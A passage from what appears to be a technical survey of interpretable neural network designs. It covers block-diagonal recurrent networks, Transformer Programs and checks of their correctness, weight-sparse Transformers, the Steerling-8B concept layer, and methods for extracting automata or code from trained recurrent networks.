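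Proofs matter here because testing on short inputs cannot rule out faults on longer ones. The researchers built a 14-state addition controller that matches the 11-state expert on every input within the training length but stops too early on longer inputs. Someone with the transition table can rule out such a fault. The original network still has tiny leftover probabilities, so its guarantee also depends on the assumption that these never build up enough to change an action, which the researchers support with experiments.

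The probabilistic version could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic. A version with unrestricted matrices learned those tasks, but its numbers are not probabilities, so the researchers had to recover its states by grouping the hidden states after training.

### Splitting the state into blocks

An automaton suits inputs made of symbols, but it can hold only a rough version of a temperature or an electricity price. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, keep continuous memory and reduce the mixing between units. They divide the hidden state into K small groups, each of which updates from its own previous values and the input:

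$$h_t^{(k)} = \phi\big(W_h^{(k)} h_{t-1}^{(k)} + W_x^{(k)} x_t + b^{(k)}\big), \qquad h_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_f^{(k)} h_t^{(k)}$$

This is the same as making the recurrent matrix block-diagonal, with small square blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A layer with 128 units and blocks of size two has 256 recurrent weights instead of 16,384.

The blocks are easiest to describe without the function $\phi$ and the offsets. A block of size one holds a single number, which it multiplies by a constant $\lambda$ at each step. An input from j steps ago then contributes

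$$\lambda^j w\, x_{t-j}$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the contribution falls to 80%, 64% and 51% of its original size over three steps. A reader could describe this block as a memory that halves about every three steps.

A block of size two can also oscillate. In its simplest form it rotates a pair of numbers by an angle $\theta$ and shrinks them by a factor $\gamma$. If the input enters through the first number, its contribution to that number after j steps is

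$$\gamma^j \cos(j\theta)\, w\, x_{t-j}$$

For hourly data, an angle of 15 degrees gives a daily cycle. With $\gamma = 0.98$, an input's contribution to the first number is zero after 6 hours, -0.78 times its original size after 12 hours and 0.62 times after 24. Trained blocks are rarely this tidy, but a reader can calculate the pattern from the block's four weights, and it is always either a fading wave or a pair of decays.

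Cai and colleagues prove that, after a change of coordinates, blocks of size two can approximate any network's recurrent matrix as closely as desired, while blocks of size one cannot. In a simulation, prediction error dropped sharply when the block size rose from one to two and changed little with larger blocks.

They tested blocks of size two in ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and a Transformer with recurrent memory. The forecasting tasks were to predict the oil temperature of electricity transformers and a weather measurement. The table shows the number of wins in 32 comparisons, with ties counted for both sides, and the accuracy on three classification tasks. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then for the version with blocks.

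| Task | Ordinary recurrent network | LSTM | GRU | Recurrent Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, wins | 7 → 27 | 7 → 26 | 8 → 26 | 15 → 21 |
| Digits, pixels in scrambled order | 90.3% → 93.9% | 94.2% → 94.1% | 94.4% → 94.7% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| Colour photographs, pixel by pixel | 31.8% → 36.4% | 66.4% → 66.4% | 70.6% → 70.1% | 74.0% → 74.1% |
| Worm movements | 43.3% → 43.6% | 42.8% → 43.6% | 42.8% → 43.3% | 58.4% → 61.0% |

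Splitting the state reduced accuracy very little in any of the four designs. But the simplest design, ParaRNN, can be much less accurate than an LSTM. On the photographs, ParaRNN scored 36.4% and the LSTM 66.4%. In forecasting, however, ParaRNN had a lower squared error than the ordinary LSTM in 15 of 16 settings and tied in the other. A small set of decays and waves therefore seems well suited to these forecasts, but not to recognising photographs.

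The patterns describe a trained network only approximately, because the function $\phi$ changes the rate of decay. When $\phi$ is tanh, a block with $\lambda = 0.8$ keeps about 80% of a small change in its memory if its total input is near zero, but only 34% if the total is 1. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear function can speed up forgetting or erase the memory.

The blocks also mix after they update. Each matrix $W_f^{(k)}$ spreads one block across the whole output, and in a network with several layers, every block in the second layer takes input from all blocks in the first. The forecasting models had two layers and combined the blocks through a further neural network, so their forecasts were not simple sums of decays and waves. Cai and colleagues count the patterns that ordinary trained networks contain but do not trace any ParaRNN forecast back to particular blocks. In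 the LSTM version, the gates also change how much memory is kept at each step, so a block no longer has a single rate of decay.

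## Transformers built to be read

A Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the sequence, rather than a single hidden state that a designer could restrict to a few values or split into blocks. Each layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them. After several layers, one number can be the sum of contributions from dozens of components, so mixing is as much of a problem as in a recurrent network's memory.

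Designers have tried to make different parts of the Transformer readable. Transformer Programs turn an entire small network into Python code. Weight-sparse Transformers have so few connections that people can trace how they produce some behaviours. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, keeps an opaque Transformer and makes only its last step readable.

### Transformer Programs

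In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) give every variable its own place in the residual stream. Each position starts with two variables, its token (the symbol at that position) and its position number. Each component then writes its result to a new place instead of adding it to existing values. A model with two layers and two attention heads per layer therefore ends with six variables per position, and a reader can name each one and say which component wrote it.

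An attention head in this design applies a matching rule. For each value of one variable at the current position, the rule specifies the value that a second variable must have at another position. The head copies a third variable from the closest position that matches. If no position matches, it uses a start marker at the beginning of the sequence.

Friedman and colleagues trained a small model on sequences that pair letters with numbers. When a letter appears again, the model must output the number that followed it before. For the sequence a, 3, b, 1, a, the answer is 3:

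| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 3 | b | 1 | a |
| Head 1: token at the previous position | start | a | 3 | b | 1 |

The rule for head 1 matches each position with the one before it. The rule for head 2 matches a position whose token is "a" with a position where head 1 wrote "a". At position 5, head 2 therefore matches position 2 and copies the token there, which is 3.

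If the inputs were symbols, one such head could also solve sign recall by matching the trigger with position 1 and copying the token from there.

Other heads count instead of copying. Every position carries a constant 1, and these heads add up the 1s at all matching positions. The feed-forward layers, which work on one position at a time, become lookup tables. A final layer scores each possible answer, and the model outputs the one with the highest score.

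Friedman and colleagues learn a probability for each option in these rules, using Gumbel-Softmax with a falling temperature. After training, they keep the most probable option and convert each rule into a Python function made of if-statements. The program computes the same function as the discrete network, so a programmer can pause it at any line and inspect the variables. They report results similar to standard Transformers of comparable size on sorting, bracket matching, text classification and finding names in text.

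### Checking the programs

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of these models on nine tasks. Earlier evaluations had scored each output token separately, but Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right. They then tried to improve the models, mostly by changing the training examples, and searched for inputs that the improved models still got wrong.

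In the histogram task, the model labels each symbol with the number of times it occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. In the double histogram task, it labels each symbol with the number of distinct symbols that are equally common. In the frequency ranking task, it lists the distinct symbols from most to least common, with ties in order of first appearance. The table shows the best model for each task.

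| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct | Whole answers correct after changes | Errors found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 97.5% | 100% | no |
| Frequency ranking | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% | yes |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% | yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% | yes |

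A gap between the two scores is expected, because a model that gets each of six tokens right 83% of the time, independently, gets all six right only about a third of the time. The improved score for frequency ranking is also hard to compare with the original, because the new test contained more ties and the score was measured on the soft model rather than the extracted program.

Soft and discrete versions of the same model can differ greatly in accuracy. Partway through training, an addition model with soft choices got 90.5% of whole answers right. The Python program extracted from the same checkpoint got only 14.2% right, even though its test was more lenient because it ignored filler symbols. The cause is much the same as in hardened soft trees. Once a head that averaged two variables has to choose one, later components no longer receive the mixture they were trained on.

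Gradually hardening the choices during training helps, but not reliably. The same addition model finished its full training run at 56.1%. On the double histogram task, all five training runs scored above 99.8% while the choices were soft, but only one final program had a perfect score, and the worst fell to 32%.

A program can score perfectly on its test set and still contain errors. Lee and colleagues translated a histogram program with a perfect score into logical constraints and used a solver to search for inputs that it gets wrong. Given seven copies of the symbol 4, the program outputs 6 at every position instead of 7. The code shows that the program counts the seven matches correctly, but its final layer can output only answers that occurred in the training data, the largest of which was 6. With six symbols, only 6 of the 279,936 possible sequences of length seven repeat a single symbol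 throughout, so random training and test sets rarely contain one.

Lee and colleagues ran a second histogram model, trained from a different random seed, on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven symbols. It failed on 42 of them, including all 6 sequences in which a symbol occurs seven times. The other 36 failures were among the 216 sequences in which a symbol occurs six times. The missing answer does not explain those 36, because 6 was an available answer. A test on 2,000 sequences drawn uniformly at random from the full set would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time.

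To repair the model, Lee and colleagues generated 45% of the training examples with high counts, which also made 7 a possible answer, and retrained it from five random seeds. In discrete form, all five networks correctly answered all 335,922 sequences of up to seven symbols. This is as conclusive as a proof for those lengths, but it does not show whether the networks are correct on longer sequences.

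The repaired program reaches the right answer by an odd route. For seven copies of 4, these are the contributions to the scores of the two leading answers:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.8 | -7.0 |
| The counts at all seven positions added up, 49 | 102.8 | 192.6 |
| Everything else | -57.2 | -117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The correct count pushes the program toward the wrong answer, but the sum of the counts outweighs it. Someone who read only the counting function would assume that the program just outputs the count.

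Adding difficult examples did not work for every task. When Lee and colleagues added high-count examples to the sorting data, the average number of failures rose from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 inputs. Only one of about 30 retraining runs produced a sorting model without errors.

Reading the code can also explain an error without leading to a repair. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct frequency ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the original program outputs 4, 4, 1. At the second position, the scores are:

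| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | -8.58 | -1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The program counts the 4s correctly, but the final layer gives that count a weight that leads the program to choose the wrong symbol. The retrained program outputs 4, 1, 1, and a correct count again contributes to a wrong answer.

These traces explain individual answers, but Lee and colleagues did not recover the overall method of either ranking program. Each program has 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines of Python. A reader can follow every line, but the whole program is still hard to understand, as with the decision trees for finite-memory controllers.

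Checking every input also soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer. For double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes to check sequences of six symbols and had not finished checking sequences of seven after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 seven-symbol sequences. There are about 3.7 quadrillion sequences of 20 symbols.

The restricted components can also make correct programs large. Lee and colleagues wrote reference programs by hand to see what the design could express. Their addition program needs n + 2 layers for numbers with n digits, because it passes carries from layer to layer. Their ranking program uses a lookup table that grows roughly as $N^V$ for sequences of length N with V different symbols. With six symbols, doubling the length makes this table about 64 times larger. Smaller programs may exist, but nobody has shown that training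 would find them.

### Fitting formulas to a discrete network

Transformer Programs work with symbols and bounded whole numbers, which makes them unsuitable for continuous quantities such as temperature or location. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which stores a real number in each variable. Its attention heads only copy numbers between sequence positions, and small networks, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic. As in Transformer Programs, gradually lowering a temperature parameter during training turns soft choices into discrete ones.

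Zhang and colleagues then infer each part's function from its behaviour. They test whether each attention head usually copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. They record each small network's inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits them.

One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The extracted program first computes

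$$v = 3.57\,(x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41) - 0.61$$

and then outputs $-0.56v + 0.17x_t + 0.17x_{t-1}$, once duplicate copies of the previous bit are combined. Multiplied out, this is

$$0.99\,x_t + 0.99\,x_{t-1} - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1} + 0.01$$

Apart from rounding, this is $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. Few people would recognise the rule in the first version, so readers rely largely on the algebraic simplification to understand it.

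The fitting step makes this code less direct than a Transformer Program. The discrete network is interpretable by design, but each fitted formula stands in for one of its parts, so someone has to check how closely the two match. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks. The failures included a division task (67%) and a physics task called "magnetic" (2%). Zhang and colleagues also recovered accurate formulas for five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average. MIPS cannot handle tasks of this kind. But they chose tasks whose rules their formula language could express, so the success rate would probably be lower on an arbitrary set.

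The same data can also lead to different correct programs. For a simulated spring, the model normally learned to compute each output from the two before it:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

When Zhang and colleagues hid those two outputs, the model learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$ instead. Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so both describe the same motion. As with the two lending models, each formula is faithful to its own model but does not establish how the spring works.

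Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that small components limit what the model can do. If a calculation has to combine information from many positions or carry a state forward, the number of layers may have to grow with the length of the sequence.

### Transformers with few connections

Another approach keeps the standard components of a Transformer but removes most of the connections between them. Constraining one kind of component may not be enough, because the network can mix concepts elsewhere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, discuss an earlier design called SoLU, which made neurons compete so that each would respond to a single concept. More neurons became interpretable, but the network also encoded other information in small neuron values, which a later scaling step amplified.

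In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained Transformers to predict Python code while limiting the number of nonzero weights in every matrix. After each training step, they kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If a row contains 0.9, -0.1, 0.05 and -0.7 and only two weights may stay, it becomes 0.9, 0, 0, -0.7. A zeroed weight still received a gradient, so it could become nonzero again if it became useful. The limit tightened gradually, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

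To test whether this makes the model easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they look for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that can still do it. They fix every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training data, so it can't respond to the input. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

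Gao and colleagues measured circuit size by counting the edges in each circuit and averaging over the tasks. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with equal loss on the training data. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the network severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, whose sign determines the closing mark. By contrast, Karpathy and colleagues found an LSTM cell that tracked quotations, but did not show how the cell worked or how the rest of the network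 used it.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Code so far | Average signal | Model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens | 0.10 | flat, correct |
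| Nested list, 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens | 0.20 | nested, correct |
| Nested list, 2 opening brackets in 40 tokens | 0.05 | flat, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause the model to make an error, and both the complete model and dense models of similar ability made it. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Successful predictions like these are better evidence of faithfulness than the circuit's size, because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

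Even so, these circuits cover very little of what the models do. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then explained them by hand, spending about a day of work on each. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and attention channels and neurons omitted from the simplified account add another 1,217. This circuit would be hard to find by reading the weights without a task to narrow the search. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

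Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation for training and use than dense models of comparable ability. For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a readable model as capable as the leading ones.

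They are therefore also trying to use sparse models to study dense ones, by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and learning translations between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. The sparse model here is a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so its faithfulness again has to be checked with such tests.

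### Testing individual weights

The circuits show that some groups of weights are understandable for a chosen task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests single weights over all kinds of text. The method sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python rules that might describe those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark", and the method keeps the best one.

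To score a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switch the weight back on only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight:

| Weight switched on | Loss | Share of the damage repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Only where the rule applies | 2.001 | 90% |
| Only where the rule does not apply | 2.008 | 20% |

The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 - 0.2, so it is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The second requirement excludes rules such as "always", which would repair all the damage without describing anything.

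The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, the rule had to work reliably on ten sets of text that were not used to choose it.

| Model | Same text | Ten new sets of text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

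The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share from 1.5% to 9.6%. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. The drop between the columns shows how easily a language model can write a convincing rule that does not hold up.

Even in the best model, most nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. The test covered only weights in the feed-forward layers. A rule that passes it describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight contributes or how it works with other weights. Barez and colleagues describe interpretability as a spectrum, and these results put weight-sparse Transformers well ahead of dense ones but far from fully readable.

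### A concept layer in a large language model

Guide Labs made its language model, Steerling-8B, readable at a single point. Madsen and colleagues insert a concept layer between the Transformer and the final layer that scores the possible next words. It is meant to satisfy the company's five conditions for a built-in explanation. The layer splits the Transformer's output h, a long list of numbers, into three parts:

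$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers the named concepts. Each has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the text, and an embedding $K_i$, which is a fixed list of numbers. The second sum does the same for a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the model develops during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave out.

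The final layer multiplies h by a list of weights for each word. Because this is a plain weighted sum, the score splits into the same parts. In the earlier example, the word "goal" had a score of 4.0. If the lists had only two numbers and the weights for "goal" were (2, 1), that score could arise as follows:

| Part | Activation | Embedding | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.8 | (1, 1) | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
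| Business | 0.3 | (2, -1) | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Residual | none | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

For "sport", the dot product of the embedding (1, 1) and the weights (2, 1) is 2 + 1 = 3, which the activation scales to 2.4.

The three parts always sum exactly to h because the residual is defined as h minus the other two. This would hold even if the concepts were meaningless and the residual carried all the useful information. The explanation is informative only if training makes the concepts match their names and keeps the residual small. Madsen and colleagues therefore randomly drop parts of the residual during training, so that the model cannot rely on it, and penalise overlap between named and unnamed concepts. They also sometimes replace the predicted concept values with the correct ones, which limits concept leakage.

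The correct values come from an automated labelling system. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and Guide Labs grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A second model then labelled the full training text. Each label applies to a whole passage, so Steerling-8B has to work out which words express the concept. If it gives "sport" activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three words, the training method treats the probability that the passage contains sport as

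$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

and compares that with the label.

In a pilot study, Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognise the concepts. Participants saw the words most typical of a concept and rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar concepts 2.72. The automatic names therefore suit the labelled text, but these ratings don't show whether the trained model uses the concepts in the same sense. To test that, the researchers had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the words that its embedding favours most in Steerling-8B, and the ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5.

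On average, 87.6% of the score, measured by the size of the contributions, comes from the concept layer's named and unnamed concepts, and the other 12.4% comes from the residual. The named concepts' share is therefore less than 87.6%. In the "goal" example, named and unnamed concepts together would supply 95% of the score by the same measure, but the named concepts supply only 82.5%.

People can also use the concept layer to change the model's output, either by adding a concept's embedding to steer the text towards that concept or by suppressing the concept. Subtracting a concept can have side effects. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted one for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their weights pointed in the opposite direction to the concept. They now lower only the scores of words that the concept makes more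 likely. To steer towards a concept, they add its embedding inside the Transformer, several layers before the concept layer. The change then passes through layers that nobody can read, so the concept layer's exact arithmetic does not predict its effect.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained matching models with and without it, across three orders of magnitude of computation. They tested standard language models, which predict one word at a time, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in blocks of masked words. If the concept layer did more harm at larger scales, the models with it would improve more slowly as computation increased. The table shows how much the best achievable loss falls with each tenfold increase in computation, calculated from the fitted curves.

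| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion | 11% | 15% |

The models with concepts improved slightly faster, so the experiments give no sign of a growing performance penalty. Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset. They do not claim that concepts speed up learning, because the smallest models with concepts were at an artificial disadvantage. The number of concepts is the same at every scale, so the concept layer made up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but 4% of Steerling-8B. The small models therefore started from an unusually high loss, which makes the later improvement look steeper.

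Steerling-8B performed somewhat worse than the trends in smaller models predicted. Its loss was 2.72, compared with the 2.61 predicted by the fitted curve. Among the smaller models, the share of the score passing through the concept layer had risen with computation. Extrapolating that rise gave 91.5% for Steerling-8B, but the actual share was 87.6%.

On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B's average is within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more computation. This shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but it is a poor measure of how much the layer reduces performance. The other models also differ in training data and design, and their extra computation alone could explain some or all of the gap. The paired experiments isolate the layer's effect much better, although they used far smaller models.

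Another reason the performance loss is small is that the design constrains little of the model. About 96% of Steerling-8B's parameters lie outside the concept layer, and almost all of those are in a Transformer whose internal calculations are as hard to interpret as any other Transformer's.

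## Extracting automata and trees from trained recurrent networks

Translating an ordinary trained recurrent network into an automaton, a program or a tree gives a description of the whole network. The translation is usually a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. Many studies instead report how often the translation matches the rule that generated the training data. If the network has learned the wrong rule, an accurate translation will score badly on this measure.

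### Clustering hidden states

The oldest approach assumes that a well-trained network's hidden states gather in a few regions, one for each state of an automaton. It needs the network, a sample of strings and a number of clusters, k:

1. Run the network on the strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Sort the recorded states into k clusters, usually with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
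3. For each cluster and symbol, keep the most frequent next cluster, as with the centres of state-regularized networks.
4. Merge clusters that behave identically.

The output is a transition table that also marks each state as accepting or rejecting.

Suppose a network has learned to accept strings that never contain two 1s in a row. The correct automaton has three states: "safe", "just read a 1" and "broken". With k = 2, the clustering may combine the first two, since the network accepts in both. When the next symbol is 1, the combined cluster might lead back to itself in 600 of 900 cases and to "broken" in the other 300. The table keeps only the more common transition, so the extracted automaton accepts every string. Setting k too high does less harm, because the last step removes duplicate states.

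In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested this procedure on the seven Tomita grammars. They used second-order networks, which multiply every memory value by every input. For each grammar, they trained ten networks and tried every k from 3 to 15. On average, 75% of the extractions produced a correct automaton, with a low of 50% on the third grammar and a high of 100% on the first. Many of the failures occurred when k was below 8.

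The network design matters as much as k. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with five designs, each trained to 100% accuracy on its training strings. On the two hardest grammars, only second-order networks and a close relative, not the gated LSTMs or GRUs, ever produced a correct automaton. One of these grammars accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, so changing any single bit of an accepted string causes it to be rejected. The researchers suggest that gated networks may store such states without separating them in space, in which case a distance-based method cannot find them.

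The 2017 experiments also show why a correct automaton can be a poor explanation. After ten passes through the training data for the third grammar, one network classified 99% of short test strings correctly, but only 9% of 200-symbol strings. The automaton extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly, so using it to predict the network's output on those strings would give the wrong answer 91% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that extracted automata may be a way to handle long sequences better in such cases, which is reasonable if the aim is to recover the grammar.

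### Learning from queries and counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if not, returns a string on which they differ.

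Take the network that rejects two 1s in a row. L\* first asks about the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L\* proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts everything. The string 11 is a counterexample. L\* now also asks what happens when a 1 follows each string, and extends the table until every new row matches an existing one:

| String | Accepted? | Accepted after adding a 1? |
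|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 10 | yes | yes |
| 11 | no | no |
| 110 | no | no |
| 111 | no | no |

The rows have three different patterns, which become the three states. The string 10 has the same pattern as the empty string, so reading a 0 after a 1 leads back to the starting state. No string distinguishes this second proposal from the network, so L\* stops.

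Running the network on a string answers a membership query, but an equivalence query covers infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer to an equivalence query by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and treating each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. They then explore the two automata in parallel.

Suppose the strings 0 and 1 lead to the same region but to different states of the proposal. The proposal accepts 01 and rejects 11, so Weiss and colleagues run both strings through the network. If the network also accepts 01 and rejects 11, the region was too coarse and they split it. If the network accepts 11, that string is a counterexample, and L\* revises the proposal. Every state in the final automaton therefore reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. But the search can end before it has found every difference, so the automaton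 is not guaranteed to be equivalent to the network.

Weiss and colleagues' method recovered all seven Tomita grammars from GRUs with 100 units per layer, in under two seconds each. They also trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on larger random automata. For 36 of these networks, extraction finished and recovered the training language exactly. For GRUs trained on ten-state automata with three symbols, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, even at a length of 1,000. An older method that divides each hidden value into equal intervals often produced over 60,000 states for the same networks without finishing in 1,000 seconds.

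The counterexamples can be more useful than the automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU to recognise balanced brackets among letters, and it classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each counterexample led L\* to add one more level of nesting to its automaton, until the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling reached a nesting depth of only two and found no such error.

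An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign, so it had learned the wrong rule. The extraction failed to recover the rule it had learned. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

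### Inserting a quantized bottleneck

Another approach changes the network so that its memory becomes discrete. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, apply it to recurrent networks that choose actions in games:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each screen image.
2. For each kind of record, train a small network that compresses the numbers into a code and then reconstructs them. Each entry of the code must be -1, 0 or 1.
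3. Insert these two networks into the original, so that its memory and its view of the screen pass through the codes.
4. If performance has dropped, continue training until the altered network matches the original's action probabilities.
5. Record which codes follow which, and merge those that behave identically.

The rounding in step 2 uses a straight-through estimator, as the splits in GradTree do. To make the value 0 easier to learn, Koul and colleagues pass each number through

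$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

before rounding. The two terms have slopes of 1.5 and -1.5 at zero, so the curve is flat there and a range of inputs rounds to 0.

With codes of 16 entries, the method found the smallest correct automaton for every Tomita grammar except the sixth, on which the network itself was only 99% accurate. With 8 entries it also failed on the fifth grammar, producing 115 states where 4 would do. On six Atari games, the best machine for each network scored as follows:

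| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Memory states | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 6 | 27 |

The Bowling machine has a single observation symbol, so it plays a fixed opening and then a loop, regardless of what is on the screen. Koul and colleagues note that this is not obvious from watching the game. In Pong, the current observation alone determines the next state, so the policy uses no memory.

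The large loss in Breakout occurs because the extracted machine does not press the fire button, which the player must do to continue after clearing the first board. This failure would barely raise an average reconstruction error, because the situation is rare in the recorded games.

People can avoid the usual problem with surrogates by deploying the altered network instead of the original, so that the machine describes the system in use, at least for transitions that occurred in the recordings. But the machine's symbols still come from an opaque image network, and Koul and colleagues did not work out what the ten Pong observations mean.

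### From hidden states to Python

A transition table grows with the number of states, even when a short formula could replace it. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that looks for such a formula. MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly in testing. It then simplifies the network's weights, groups its hidden states, and looks for bits or whole numbers in the arrangement of the groups. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the network's updates and writes them as Python code.

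For example, a single memory unit might take only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the values as 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and then work with k instead.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS reads as two bits. One bit is the output and the other is the carry. If p and q are the next two digits and c is the carry, the extracted program computes

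$$\text{output} = p \oplus q \oplus c, \qquad \text{new carry} = 1 \text{ if } p + q + c > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 for an odd number of 1s. This is the method children learn for adding in columns. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the code adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof covers the Python program, while the match between the program and the network rests on tests.

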